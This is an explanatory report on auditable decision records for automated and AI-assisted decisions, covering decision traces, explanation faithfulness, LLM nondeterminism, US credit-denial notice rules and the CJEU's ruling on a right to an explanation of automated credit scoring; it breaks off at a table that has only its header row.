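# Auditable decision paths and constraint conformance in AI systems used for regulatory and strategic decisions

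## What an auditable decision path is

Public authorities and companies use software, some of it built on artificial intelligence, to make or prepare decisions governed by rules, such as who receives a benefit, a loan or a permit. A decision like this is auditable if someone who later reads the record can establish what information the system received, which rules it applied and how the result followed from them. The decision conforms to its constraints if the result satisfies every rule that applied to it. A decision can have either property without the other, as when an office fully documents an unlawful decision.

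A hypothetical licensing office may by law grant a licence only if the applicant has paid the fee, is resident in the district and has had no conviction in the past five years. It may refuse only if at least one of those conditions fails. The second rule matters because the first does not limit refusals. On 12 March 2026 the office refuses application 4417.

### Three records of one refusal

The office's computer keeps a system log:

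```
2026-03-12 09:14:02  application 4417: intake
2026-03-12 09:14:05  application 4417: status REFUSED
2026-03-12 09:20:41  user kbrandt: approval
2026-03-12 09:20:44  application 4417: letter out
```

This is an audit trail, a chronological record of what a system and its users did. A reader learns from it that the office refused, when it did so, and under whose login, but not why.

The applicant gets a paragraph of reasons:

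> After a full review of your application and supporting documents, the office has concluded that you do not meet the standard for this licence. It gave particular weight to your recent criminal conviction.

The paragraph reads well and gives a reason, but it has no date, no rule and no link to the process that produced the refusal. If a person or program wrote it afterwards, it is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account produced after the decision and not by the process that made it.

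The last record is a decision trace, which links the one decision to its inputs, its rules, the intermediate steps and any human review.

| Condition | Rule and version | Input and its source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee paid | L-1, version 2 | Payment of 2 March 2026, from the payment service | Met |
| Resident | L-2, version 1 | Address in the district since 2017, from the population register | Met |
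| No conviction in five years | L-3, version 4 | Conviction of 18 June 2022, from the court register | Violated |

The entries below the table give the software version, the result and a note that the reviewer, K. Brandt, saw all three verdicts and the court entry and confirmed the refusal unchanged. Someone who does not know the case can now work out that the conviction was less than four years old, so the office was allowed to refuse.

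Published templates include much the same information. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) has fields for the version of each input source, the identifier and version of each rule, any human override, and the time between the system's output and the human's action. Brandt took about six and a half minutes; if she had taken two seconds, a reader would doubt that she had reviewed anything. The trade publication TechTarget makes a similar distinction between an audit trail and a "decision trail", and emphasizes what the reviewer saw. A person who takes the final step may still be relying on a summary or shortlist compiled by software.

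### Four questions about the refusal

An auditor of application 4417 can ask whether the record is complete, whether the stated reasons are the real ones, whether the decision followed the rules, and whether the software contained the right rules. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other three.

Suppose the court register timed out on the first attempt, so the service ran the case twice, and the trace holds only the second run. The refusal is still lawful and the reasons are still the real ones, but the record is incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) takes the distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the record contains every event) from financial auditing, and points out that no field reveals an event that nobody wrote down. Signatures and seals protect only the entries that exist. To find a missing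 entry, the auditor needs a second record that the licensing system does not write, such as the court register's own list of queries.

Suppose the decision is instead made by a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that produces its answer word by word and can also write out reasoning. Given the whole file, it refuses the application and cites the conviction. The conviction is real and recent, the refusal is lawful, and the office has kept every input and every word of output. The applicant's postcode may nonetheless have led to the refusal, and the conviction may appear in the explanation only because refusals usually mention something of the kind. The explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are those that produced the decision, is therefore in doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness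 from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for the judge, who has no reason to distrust it.

An auditor can check this with a counterfactual test, which changes one input and repeats the decision to see whether the result changes. If the auditor deletes the conviction and the model still refuses, the refusal did not depend on the conviction. Such tests do not observe the reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

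A decision can also break the rules openly. Suppose the conviction dated from 18 June 2019, nearly seven years before the decision. The software correctly finds all three conditions met, but Brandt overrides it and writes, sincerely, that nobody with a criminal record should hold this licence. The refusal is unlawful, even though the record is complete, the stated reason is the real one, and the software has the right rule. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that explanation methods describe how or why a system reached a decision but do not specifically reveal whether it followed the relevant rules.

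The remaining failure, an encoding error, is the hardest to see from inside the system. It is a mismatch between the rule in the law and the rule in the software. Suppose the law counts the five years from the date of conviction, but a programmer counted them from the end of the sentence. A court convicted the applicant on 10 February 2021, and the sentence ended on 10 August 2021. Under the law, the five years ended a month before the decision, but under the software's rule they had five months left. The trace is complete, the reasons are faithful, and the refusal conforms to every encoded rule, so an audit that compares decisions only with those rules will pass every such refusal. The trace still helps because it records which rule was applied, L-3, version 4. A lawyer can compare that text with the statute, and if the two differ, the office can find every other applicant refused under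 the same version.

### Met, violated, undecidable

If we delete the date of the conviction from the original trace, the court entry reads "conviction: yes; date: blank". The verdicts on the fee and on residence do not change. But we can no longer tell whether the conviction rule was met or violated, so the correct verdict on that rule is a third one, undecidable from the record.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software agents that act through other programs, gives machine-checkable policies exactly these three outcomes. It also proves that if the record format has no place for a fact that a policy needs, the policy is undecidable however many events the system logs. A licensing office whose form omits conviction dates could not defend any refusal under L-3, even if it stored millions of entries.

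Treating a blank as false, a shortcut that ordinary programming allows, is unsafe. *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020), on rules that decide who may use which computer resource, explains that if a statement about a missing value counts as false, its negation counts as true. If the date of an applicant's conviction is blank, "the applicant has a conviction from the past five years" comes out false, "no conviction in the past five years" comes out true, and the licence may go to someone convicted last month. Counting the first statement as true instead would refuse people whose convictions are thirty years old. In both cases, the trace would show a definite answer even though the date was unknown.

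A decision can sometimes be settled even when one of the facts is unknown. A grant requires all three conditions, so if the applicant had not paid the fee, the refusal would stand whatever the missing date was. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) worked out this logic for American health-privacy law in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. Their method marks each elementary fact as true, false or unknown, settles as much of the policy as the log allows, and returns a "residual policy" that contains only the unsettled part. For application 4417, the residual policy would contain only the condition that the conviction dates from before 12 March 2021. Garg, Jia and Datta estimated that software could settle every element in 17 of the HIPAA Privacy Rule's 84 clauses on the transmission of health information, and at least 80 percent of the elements in another 24.

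Much of the rest requires human judgement, such as a hospital's belief that a death was suspicious. The licensing office would have the same difficulty if its law required "good character". Garg and colleagues note that a log may also lack a fact because it is in another organisation's system, because the event is in the future, or because the log omits a past moment. They prove that adding information to a log can change an unknown verdict to true or false, but cannot change a verdict that is already settled. The proof assumes that new facts only add to old ones. A correction can still overturn a settled verdict, for example if the court finds that it entered the conviction under the wrong person's name.

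*Operational Identity* (2026) uses the verdicts pass, fail and indeterminate. It treats an indeterminate result as equivalent to no examination, not as a weak pass, because counting it as conformance would let a system that nobody can examine appear compliant.

### Traceability and replay

Drawing on legal and policy work, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. For the licence, this means following the refusal back to L-3, version 4, and from there to the court register. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cautions that tracing a decision does not adjudicate it. The record links the refusal to a rule, but somebody still has to judge whether the rule justified it.

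An auditor can also replay a past decision, repeating it from its recorded inputs, rules and software version to see whether the result is the same. A rule engine is software that applies written rules to facts and always gives the same result for the same facts and rules, so a different result means that the record is incomplete or someone has altered it. Replay also depends on how the files are organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested 44 recorded runs of an LLM-based system for developing financial strategies. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the files were organised by stage of work and linked to one another, but none could when the same files were unorganised.

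An LLM may give a different result when the same request is repeated because it usually chooses its words partly at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually draws one token at random according to them. It then adds that token to its input and repeats the process, so one different draw early in an answer can lead to a different decision at the end. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. In the paper's toy example with four tokens, the most probable one has a 64 percent chance at temperature 1, 87 percent at 0.5 and 45 percent at 2.

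Even at temperature zero, when the program normally takes the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and a server that handles many users' requests in one batch may change that order with the size of the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the last digits can determine which scores higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes how one prompt can yield different text alone and in a batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) regards exact repetition as a tractable engineering problem, and Hydari and Iqbal show that it follows if the model, the input, the random numbers and the arithmetic all stay fixed. The office may not control these. If it rents its model, the provider can update it, and *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*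 (2026) notes that an institution can then lose the ability to reproduce past decisions without changing its own systems.

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) measured how often models reach the same decision when given the same case again. Models that are now several generations old each decided whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate up to 50 invented compliance alerts, with several runs per alert. Depending on the model, all runs agreed on 68 to 100 percent of the alerts. This range is only a rough guide, because some models ran three times per alert and others eight, and more runs give more chances to disagree. A system that returns its usual answer nine times in ten will be unanimous on 73 percent of cases over three runs, but on about 43 percent over eight. The test program also filled in a default label whenever it could not read an answer, which may have inflated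 agreement. Agreement also does not show that the reasons a model gives are the real ones, since a model that always refused people because of their postcode would reach the same decision on every run, even if it gave other reasons.

### From data flows to a formal statement of the norms

Scientists have long kept provenance records, which show where data came from and what happened to it, so that others can reproduce their work. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using such records to hold automated systems to account. Their term covers the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its later effects across every system involved. They were concerned with services built from parts run by different organisations, each of which can usually track data only within its own systems. In the licensing case, a court clerk may have mistyped a date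 in 2022, and an employer may have withdrawn a job offer after the refusal. The office's own trace includes neither event. A provenance record across all three bodies could show where the error began and who is responsible for it, although Singh and colleagues say that technology alone will not solve accountability problems. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) still relies on the concept, and notes that earlier work sets out what should be traceable but does not map where the chain breaks in a very large platform's working recommender system.

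Provenance shows an auditor what happened. To also show whether it was allowed, Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed in 2020 that every contestable system come with a "compliance contract", a formal statement of the norms it must satisfy. Lawyers and engineers identify the relevant law, turn it into concrete requirements and write these in a language a computer can check. Ideally, regulators approve the result. When someone contests a decision, the examiner checks it against the contract, using the inputs, state of the world and software version from the time of the decision.

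Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30 percent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline, in part because prices within each fare tier were comparable to those of earlier years. To make "comparable" checkable, the researchers suggest that a tier's price may differ by no more than 30 percent from its five-year average on the same route and day. They chose this limit themselves, and a court could still find an increase within it abusive, so they want the regulator to agree to it before any dispute arises. They expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. It is well suited to checking a fee, an address or a date, but not "good character".

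## Credit denials in the United States: giving the specific reasons

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to get them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added the duty in 1976, along with other prohibited grounds such as race, religion and age. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, sets out the duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for the regulation since 2011 and publishes an official commentary on it.

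The applicant gets a letter of a few lines but doesn't see the lender's model or files. Checking whether the letter is accurate requires records that only the lender holds.

### What the notice must contain

The duty covers any "adverse action", including refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant after receiving all the information it normally considers. It must give the principal reasons for its decision, and it cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a lender breaks the rule if it gives a reason that played no part in the decision, even if that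 reason is true of the applicant.

The notice can still be very short. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a principal reason even if its relationship to repaying a loan is unclear, and the commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. An applicant given that reason learns that the car's age counted against them, but not whether the car was too old. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

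Many lenders decide in stages, and the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose a lender first computes a credit score and then has a loan officer review the file. If the score is too low, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the applicant passes that stage and the officer refuses the loan because of an unstable work history, the reason must come from the officer's review, even if the score also took work history into account. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. To write a correct notice, a lender therefore needs a record of which stage produced the refusal, as well as the application file.

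The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal even if it bought the credit score from an outside company. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose a credit score that it used in a refusal, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Those factors explain the score, which may be only part of the decision, and disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. If an application is missing some information but the lender has enough to decide, and refuses, it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason.

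### Complex models and the two circulars

In a traditional scorecard, each factor earns points and the lender adds them up, so anyone with the scorecard can see where an applicant lost points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody at the lender can describe. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) takes the view that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex model if it then cannot give those reasons, and not understanding its own methods is no defence.

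The bureau relied partly on the purpose of the notice. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to be able to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. An inaccurate reason defeats the second aim because the applicant then tries to fix the wrong thing.

Some lenders use post-hoc explanations of their models to find the reasons for a denial. The CFPB warned in a footnote that these explanations only approximate the model. The lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

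Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and a lender can tick one. The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), advised that if the real reason is not on the list, the lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write the reason in. Ticking the nearest match is a violation. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or the goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The bureau cited the Federal Trade Commission's 2008 allegation that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they had shopped at places such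 as pawn shops and night clubs.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a library entry from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, dates the withdrawal notice to 12 May and refers to 67 withdrawn guidance documents.

The duty to give specific reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. Only Congress can repeal the Act, and the bureau can change Regulation B only by making a new rule. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes a circular as a general statement of policy that imposes no legal requirements on anyone outside the bureau. State attorneys general and banking regulators can also enforce federal consumer law, and some of these laws let private individuals sue.

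Much of the circulars' text quoted the regulation and its commentary, and those passages were not affected. They include the ban on ticking the nearest match and an example in which a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" is too broad. But the examples about professions and shopping habits were the bureau's own, and it had qualified them with "likely". A lender can now argue more easily that a broad phrase about income covers a refusal based on profession, though it would still have to reconcile that phrase with the requirement to describe accurately the factors it scored.

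### The 2026 amendment of Regulation B

In April 2026 the bureau did change the regulation itself. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, removes the "effects test", explained below, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that would otherwise have trouble getting credit. The duty to give reasons is not among these subjects. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, lists the same three in its *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes the amendment the same way and still lists adverse action notices among the topics Regulation B covers.

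The amendment may nevertheless change what an applicant can do with a notice. Under the effects test, a practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination if it fell disproportionately on a protected group and the lender could not justify it. If a lender refused applicants because of their postcode, and most of those refused belonged to one ethnic group, a notice naming the postcode could once have been the starting point for a claim based on that pattern. The new commentary, quoted in the National Law Review, treats a neutral criterion as discrimination only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. Because a notice names the factor but not the lender's intention, the applicant would need other evidence, such as records of why the lender put the postcode into the model.

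Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued the bureau on 27 May 2026, arguing that the Act itself permits claims based on effects. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The amended regulation applies to lenders unless the court sets it aside.

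Another rule, which the bureau issued on 1 May 2026, removed the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. A rejected business is still entitled to an explanation, but outsiders lose a way to compare explanations across many refusals, which could have revealed a lender that gives everyone the same stock reason.

### Two ways to choose the principal reasons

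A low score may have several causes, so the lender needs a way to identify the principal ones. The official commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The reference group is applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark in the first method, and all applicants in the second. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either.

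Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and requires a total of 108 points. The factors are credit use (how much of their available credit the applicant has drawn), account age, and recent inquiries (how often lenders have recently checked the applicant's file). An applicant gets 65 points, and the lender denies the application.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
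|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Account age | 15 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 | 38 | 8 |
| Total | 65 | 110 | 45 | 138 | 73 |

The main reason is credit use under the first method and account age under the second, even though the applicant, scorecard and decision are the same. The reasons differ because the average for account age is 20 points higher among all applicants than among those near the pass mark, while the average for credit use is only 5 points higher. In this example, people with old accounts tend to pass comfortably, so they raise the average for all applicants but not the average for those near the pass mark.

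The choice of which reason to give matters because an applicant can pay down a balance next month if told that credit use was the problem, but can do little except wait if told it was account age.

A lender with only three factors could avoid the problem by listing them all, but when there are twenty factors and room for four reasons, the choice of reference group can determine which factors appear. The commentary forbids a lender to leave out a principal reason, but the lender's choice of method partly determines which reasons are principal. To check a notice, an auditor therefore needs to know the method and the averages as well as the applicant's points. The auditor also needs to know when the averages were calculated, because the commentary lets a lender calculate them either while developing the system or while using it, and the mix of applicants may have changed in between.

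An auditor who runs a counterfactual test by changing one factor at a time can miss factors that contributed to a refusal. Raising the applicant's credit use to 50, the average of all applicants, gives a total of 95, and the lender still refuses. Raising only account age to 50 gives 100, and raising only inquiries to 38 gives 73. None of these changes reverses the refusal, although the three factors together account for the whole shortfall. Raising both credit use and account age gives 130, which passes comfortably.

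### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

A complex model has no column of points to compare, so a lender can look for reasons with an attribution method, which divides the model's output among its inputs. One common approach uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants. In a credit decision, Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the factors.

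The calculation starts from a baseline applicant, for example one with average values. It replaces the baseline values with the real applicant's values, one factor at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. Because the order of the replacements can affect the size of each step, the method goes through every possible order and takes the average. For factor i out of a set N of n factors, the formula is:

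```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
       over every set S of factors that does not include i
```

Here v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline values. The results for all the factors add up exactly to the applicant's score minus the baseline score.

On a scorecard, the order makes no difference, because the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. Each Shapley value is the applicant's points for a factor minus the baseline's. If the baseline is the average applicant near the pass mark, the values are −25 for credit use, −15 for account age and −5 for inquiries. If it is the average of all applicants, they are −30, −35 and −8. These match the shortfalls in the table, so for a scorecard, the commentary's two methods are Shapley values with different baselines. As before, they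 give different main reasons. The Shapley formula can't be used to decide between them, because someone has to choose the baseline before calculating the values.

A more complex model still requires us to choose a baseline, and it requires other choices too. Suppose the model deducts an extra 12 points from anyone who has both heavy credit use and young accounts, and the baseline is again the average applicant near the pass mark, who has neither. If we start from the baseline and substitute the credit use of an applicant who has both, the score drops by 25 points. Substituting the applicant's account age then lowers it by 27, which is the usual 15 plus the extra 12. In the other order, account age lowers the score by 15 points and credit use by 37. Averaging the two orders gives 31 points for credit use and 21 for account age, which splits the extra deduction equally. That is a reasonable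 convention, but the model itself doesn't assign 6 points to each factor.

The calculation can also require the model to score people who could not exist. If it takes the age of the oldest account from the applicant and the average account age from the baseline, it may create someone whose oldest account is two years old but whose average account is nine. The training data contains no such person, so the score may mean little. Twenty factors also have more than a million possible subsets, so for many models the software estimates the values from a sample or uses a faster method designed for one type of model.

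Regulation B does not name Shapley values. A lender that uses them can ask whether the results are substantially similar to those of one of the two methods in the commentary, which is easy to check for a scorecard but not for a model without points per factor. The lender must still describe the factors actually scored, and it still faces the practical problem in the bureau's footnote, that somebody must check the approximation against the model. Nobody can later reconstruct how the lender chose the reasons in a particular letter unless it records the baseline, the attribution method and the software version.

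### What bank supervisors ask of the model

While a notice concerns one decision, bank supervisors examine the whole model. For 15 years their main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, its limits and its assumptions. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2.

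The new guidance still expects banks to validate their models, normally before first use. Reviewers assess and document the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and any matters of judgement. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, they may instead use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. They also compare its predictions with outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. These expectations also apply to models a bank buys, even though the vendor may withhold the code or data.

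In a brief passage on documentation, the agencies observe that adequate documentation supports risk management, for instance by helping a bank track recommendations and exceptions. The passage omits the 2011 test of whether an outsider could understand the model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

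Even a thorough validation of a bank's credit model would not show that the bank's denial notices are accurate, because the model can predict defaults very well while the program that picks the reasons uses outdated averages. Validators would have to test that program separately, for example by recalculating the reasons in a sample of notices.

The guidance also covers fewer systems than the notice duty does. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, which leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A statistical credit score is a model, but a program that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy is probably not. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also exclude generative AI, such as LLMs, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence,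 because both are new and changing fast. Banks must decide for themselves what controls such systems need. But a bank that used an LLM to refuse applications would still owe those applicants specific and accurate reasons.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models.

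The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance because it leaves room for innovation. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, agrees that SR 11-7 suited LLMs badly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The piece expects examiners to ask banks how they test and monitor these systems anyway, and notes that the Government Accountability Office had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. If examiners do ask, banks will have to produce records without knowing in advance what the records should contain.

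### Canada and the American states

By contrast, Guideline E-23 from Canada's federal financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year left to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Like SR 26-2, the guideline tells institutions how to manage models, so it does not replace a notice to a refused applicant.

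States are also adding their own rules. Colorado published draft regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2026, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's newsletter of 24 September. The draft does not bind lenders and may still change. The newsletter also reported that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had released a framework for state examiners who review AI, and that the Mortgage Bankers Association was suing New Jersey over the state's rule on disparate impact, the legal term for the kind of claim that the effects test allowed. A refusal based on a postcode might therefore still be open to challenge under state law, even where the amended Regulation B no longer supports a claim.

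## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

In the United States, a lender owes reasons to everyone it refuses. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, a person can ask for an explanation of any automated decision that seriously affects them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

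The decisions in question fall under Article 22, which prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

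The regulation does not say how detailed "meaningful information" has to be. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### A very good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a phone contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment to her. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court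 ruled that this information did not let her understand her score. The decision became final, but D&B gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce it because it thought D&B had already done enough.

CK then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine exactly what D&B had to disclose to her. The expert said D&B should disclose the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, a range of ages that all score the same). D&B should also provide a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

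The score that D&B disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the profile used to refuse her the contract classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was untrue. It asked the CJEU whether the right to an explanation includes a way to verify the explanation, since otherwise any company could make the right useless by giving incorrect information.

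### Why the scoring company owes the explanation

The phone operator, not D&B, refused CK the contract. The CJEU paused her case until it had decided whether a company that only supplies a score makes a decision. That question came from a German case, in which a woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

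On 7 December 2023 the CJEU (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. If only the bank's decision counted, the agency would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how the agency calculates the score.

The ruling relies on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An agency may therefore fall outside Article 22 if its customers treat its score as one consideration among many. If Article 22 does cover an agency, its scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring, which that court seriously doubted.

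### What the explanation must contain

In CK's case, the CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between languages. The Dutch version requires "useful" information and the Romanian version "relevant" information, while the Czech and Polish versions use "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people contest automated decisions, and they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons. It concluded that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result, even if the system was complex.

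The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. D&B could not fulfil its duty just by sending CK the formula on the expert's list, although the judgment does not rule out her seeing it. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The Swiss legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* (CDBF) considers this a good method.

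According to the English text of the judgment, CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release is not binding, but its wording better fits the duty to explain the procedure, because CK could not have known what to contest from a list of the data alone.

The CJEU also addressed the contradiction between the two results. If D&B never gave CK the profile it prepared for the operator, she can demand it as part of her personal data. D&B must also explain how it arrived at that profile and why the result differs from the one it disclosed. But the CJEU did not give her a separate right to verify the explanation. It answered that question jointly with two others, and the joint answer doesn't say how she could test the explanation. Under another part of Article 15, she can check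 that the input data are correct.

On 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services that it would now apply a high standard to explanations. A general description of the scoring method will probably not be enough, because the explanation must address the individual case. The authority warned that it can fine companies that fail to comply.

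### Trade secrets

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, because national law cannot fix the balance between access and secrecy in advance. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much of the explanation the person may see. Secrecy cannot justify withholding all of it.

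German law used to protect scoring companies more. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014, under an earlier data protection law, that secrecy took priority over transparency for the score formula, the weights and the make-up of comparison groups. Since the CK judgment, courts can no longer automatically put secrecy first when Article 22 applies.

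*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on the academic blog Recent ECL, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn the weights. Companies also have an incentive to keep the matter away from the authority. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advised them to prepare a simple explanation in the hope of avoiding having to disclose technical information such as algorithms. The advice is legitimate, since the CJEU itself asked for simple explanations. But if a company offers one and claims no secret, an independent reader will see the formula only if the authority uses its power to demand it or a court orders its disclosure.

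### Telling a simplification from a false account

Every understandable explanation of a complicated calculation leaves something out. A court therefore needs a way to tell an honest simplification from an inaccurate one, but neither judgment provides a test. Suppose a scoring company awards up to ten points for each of three factors, averages the points, and passes anyone with an average of at least 5. It tells a refused applicant that the factors counted equally, but the software counts one of them, the address, three times.

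| Factor | Applicant's points | Weight as stated | Weight in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
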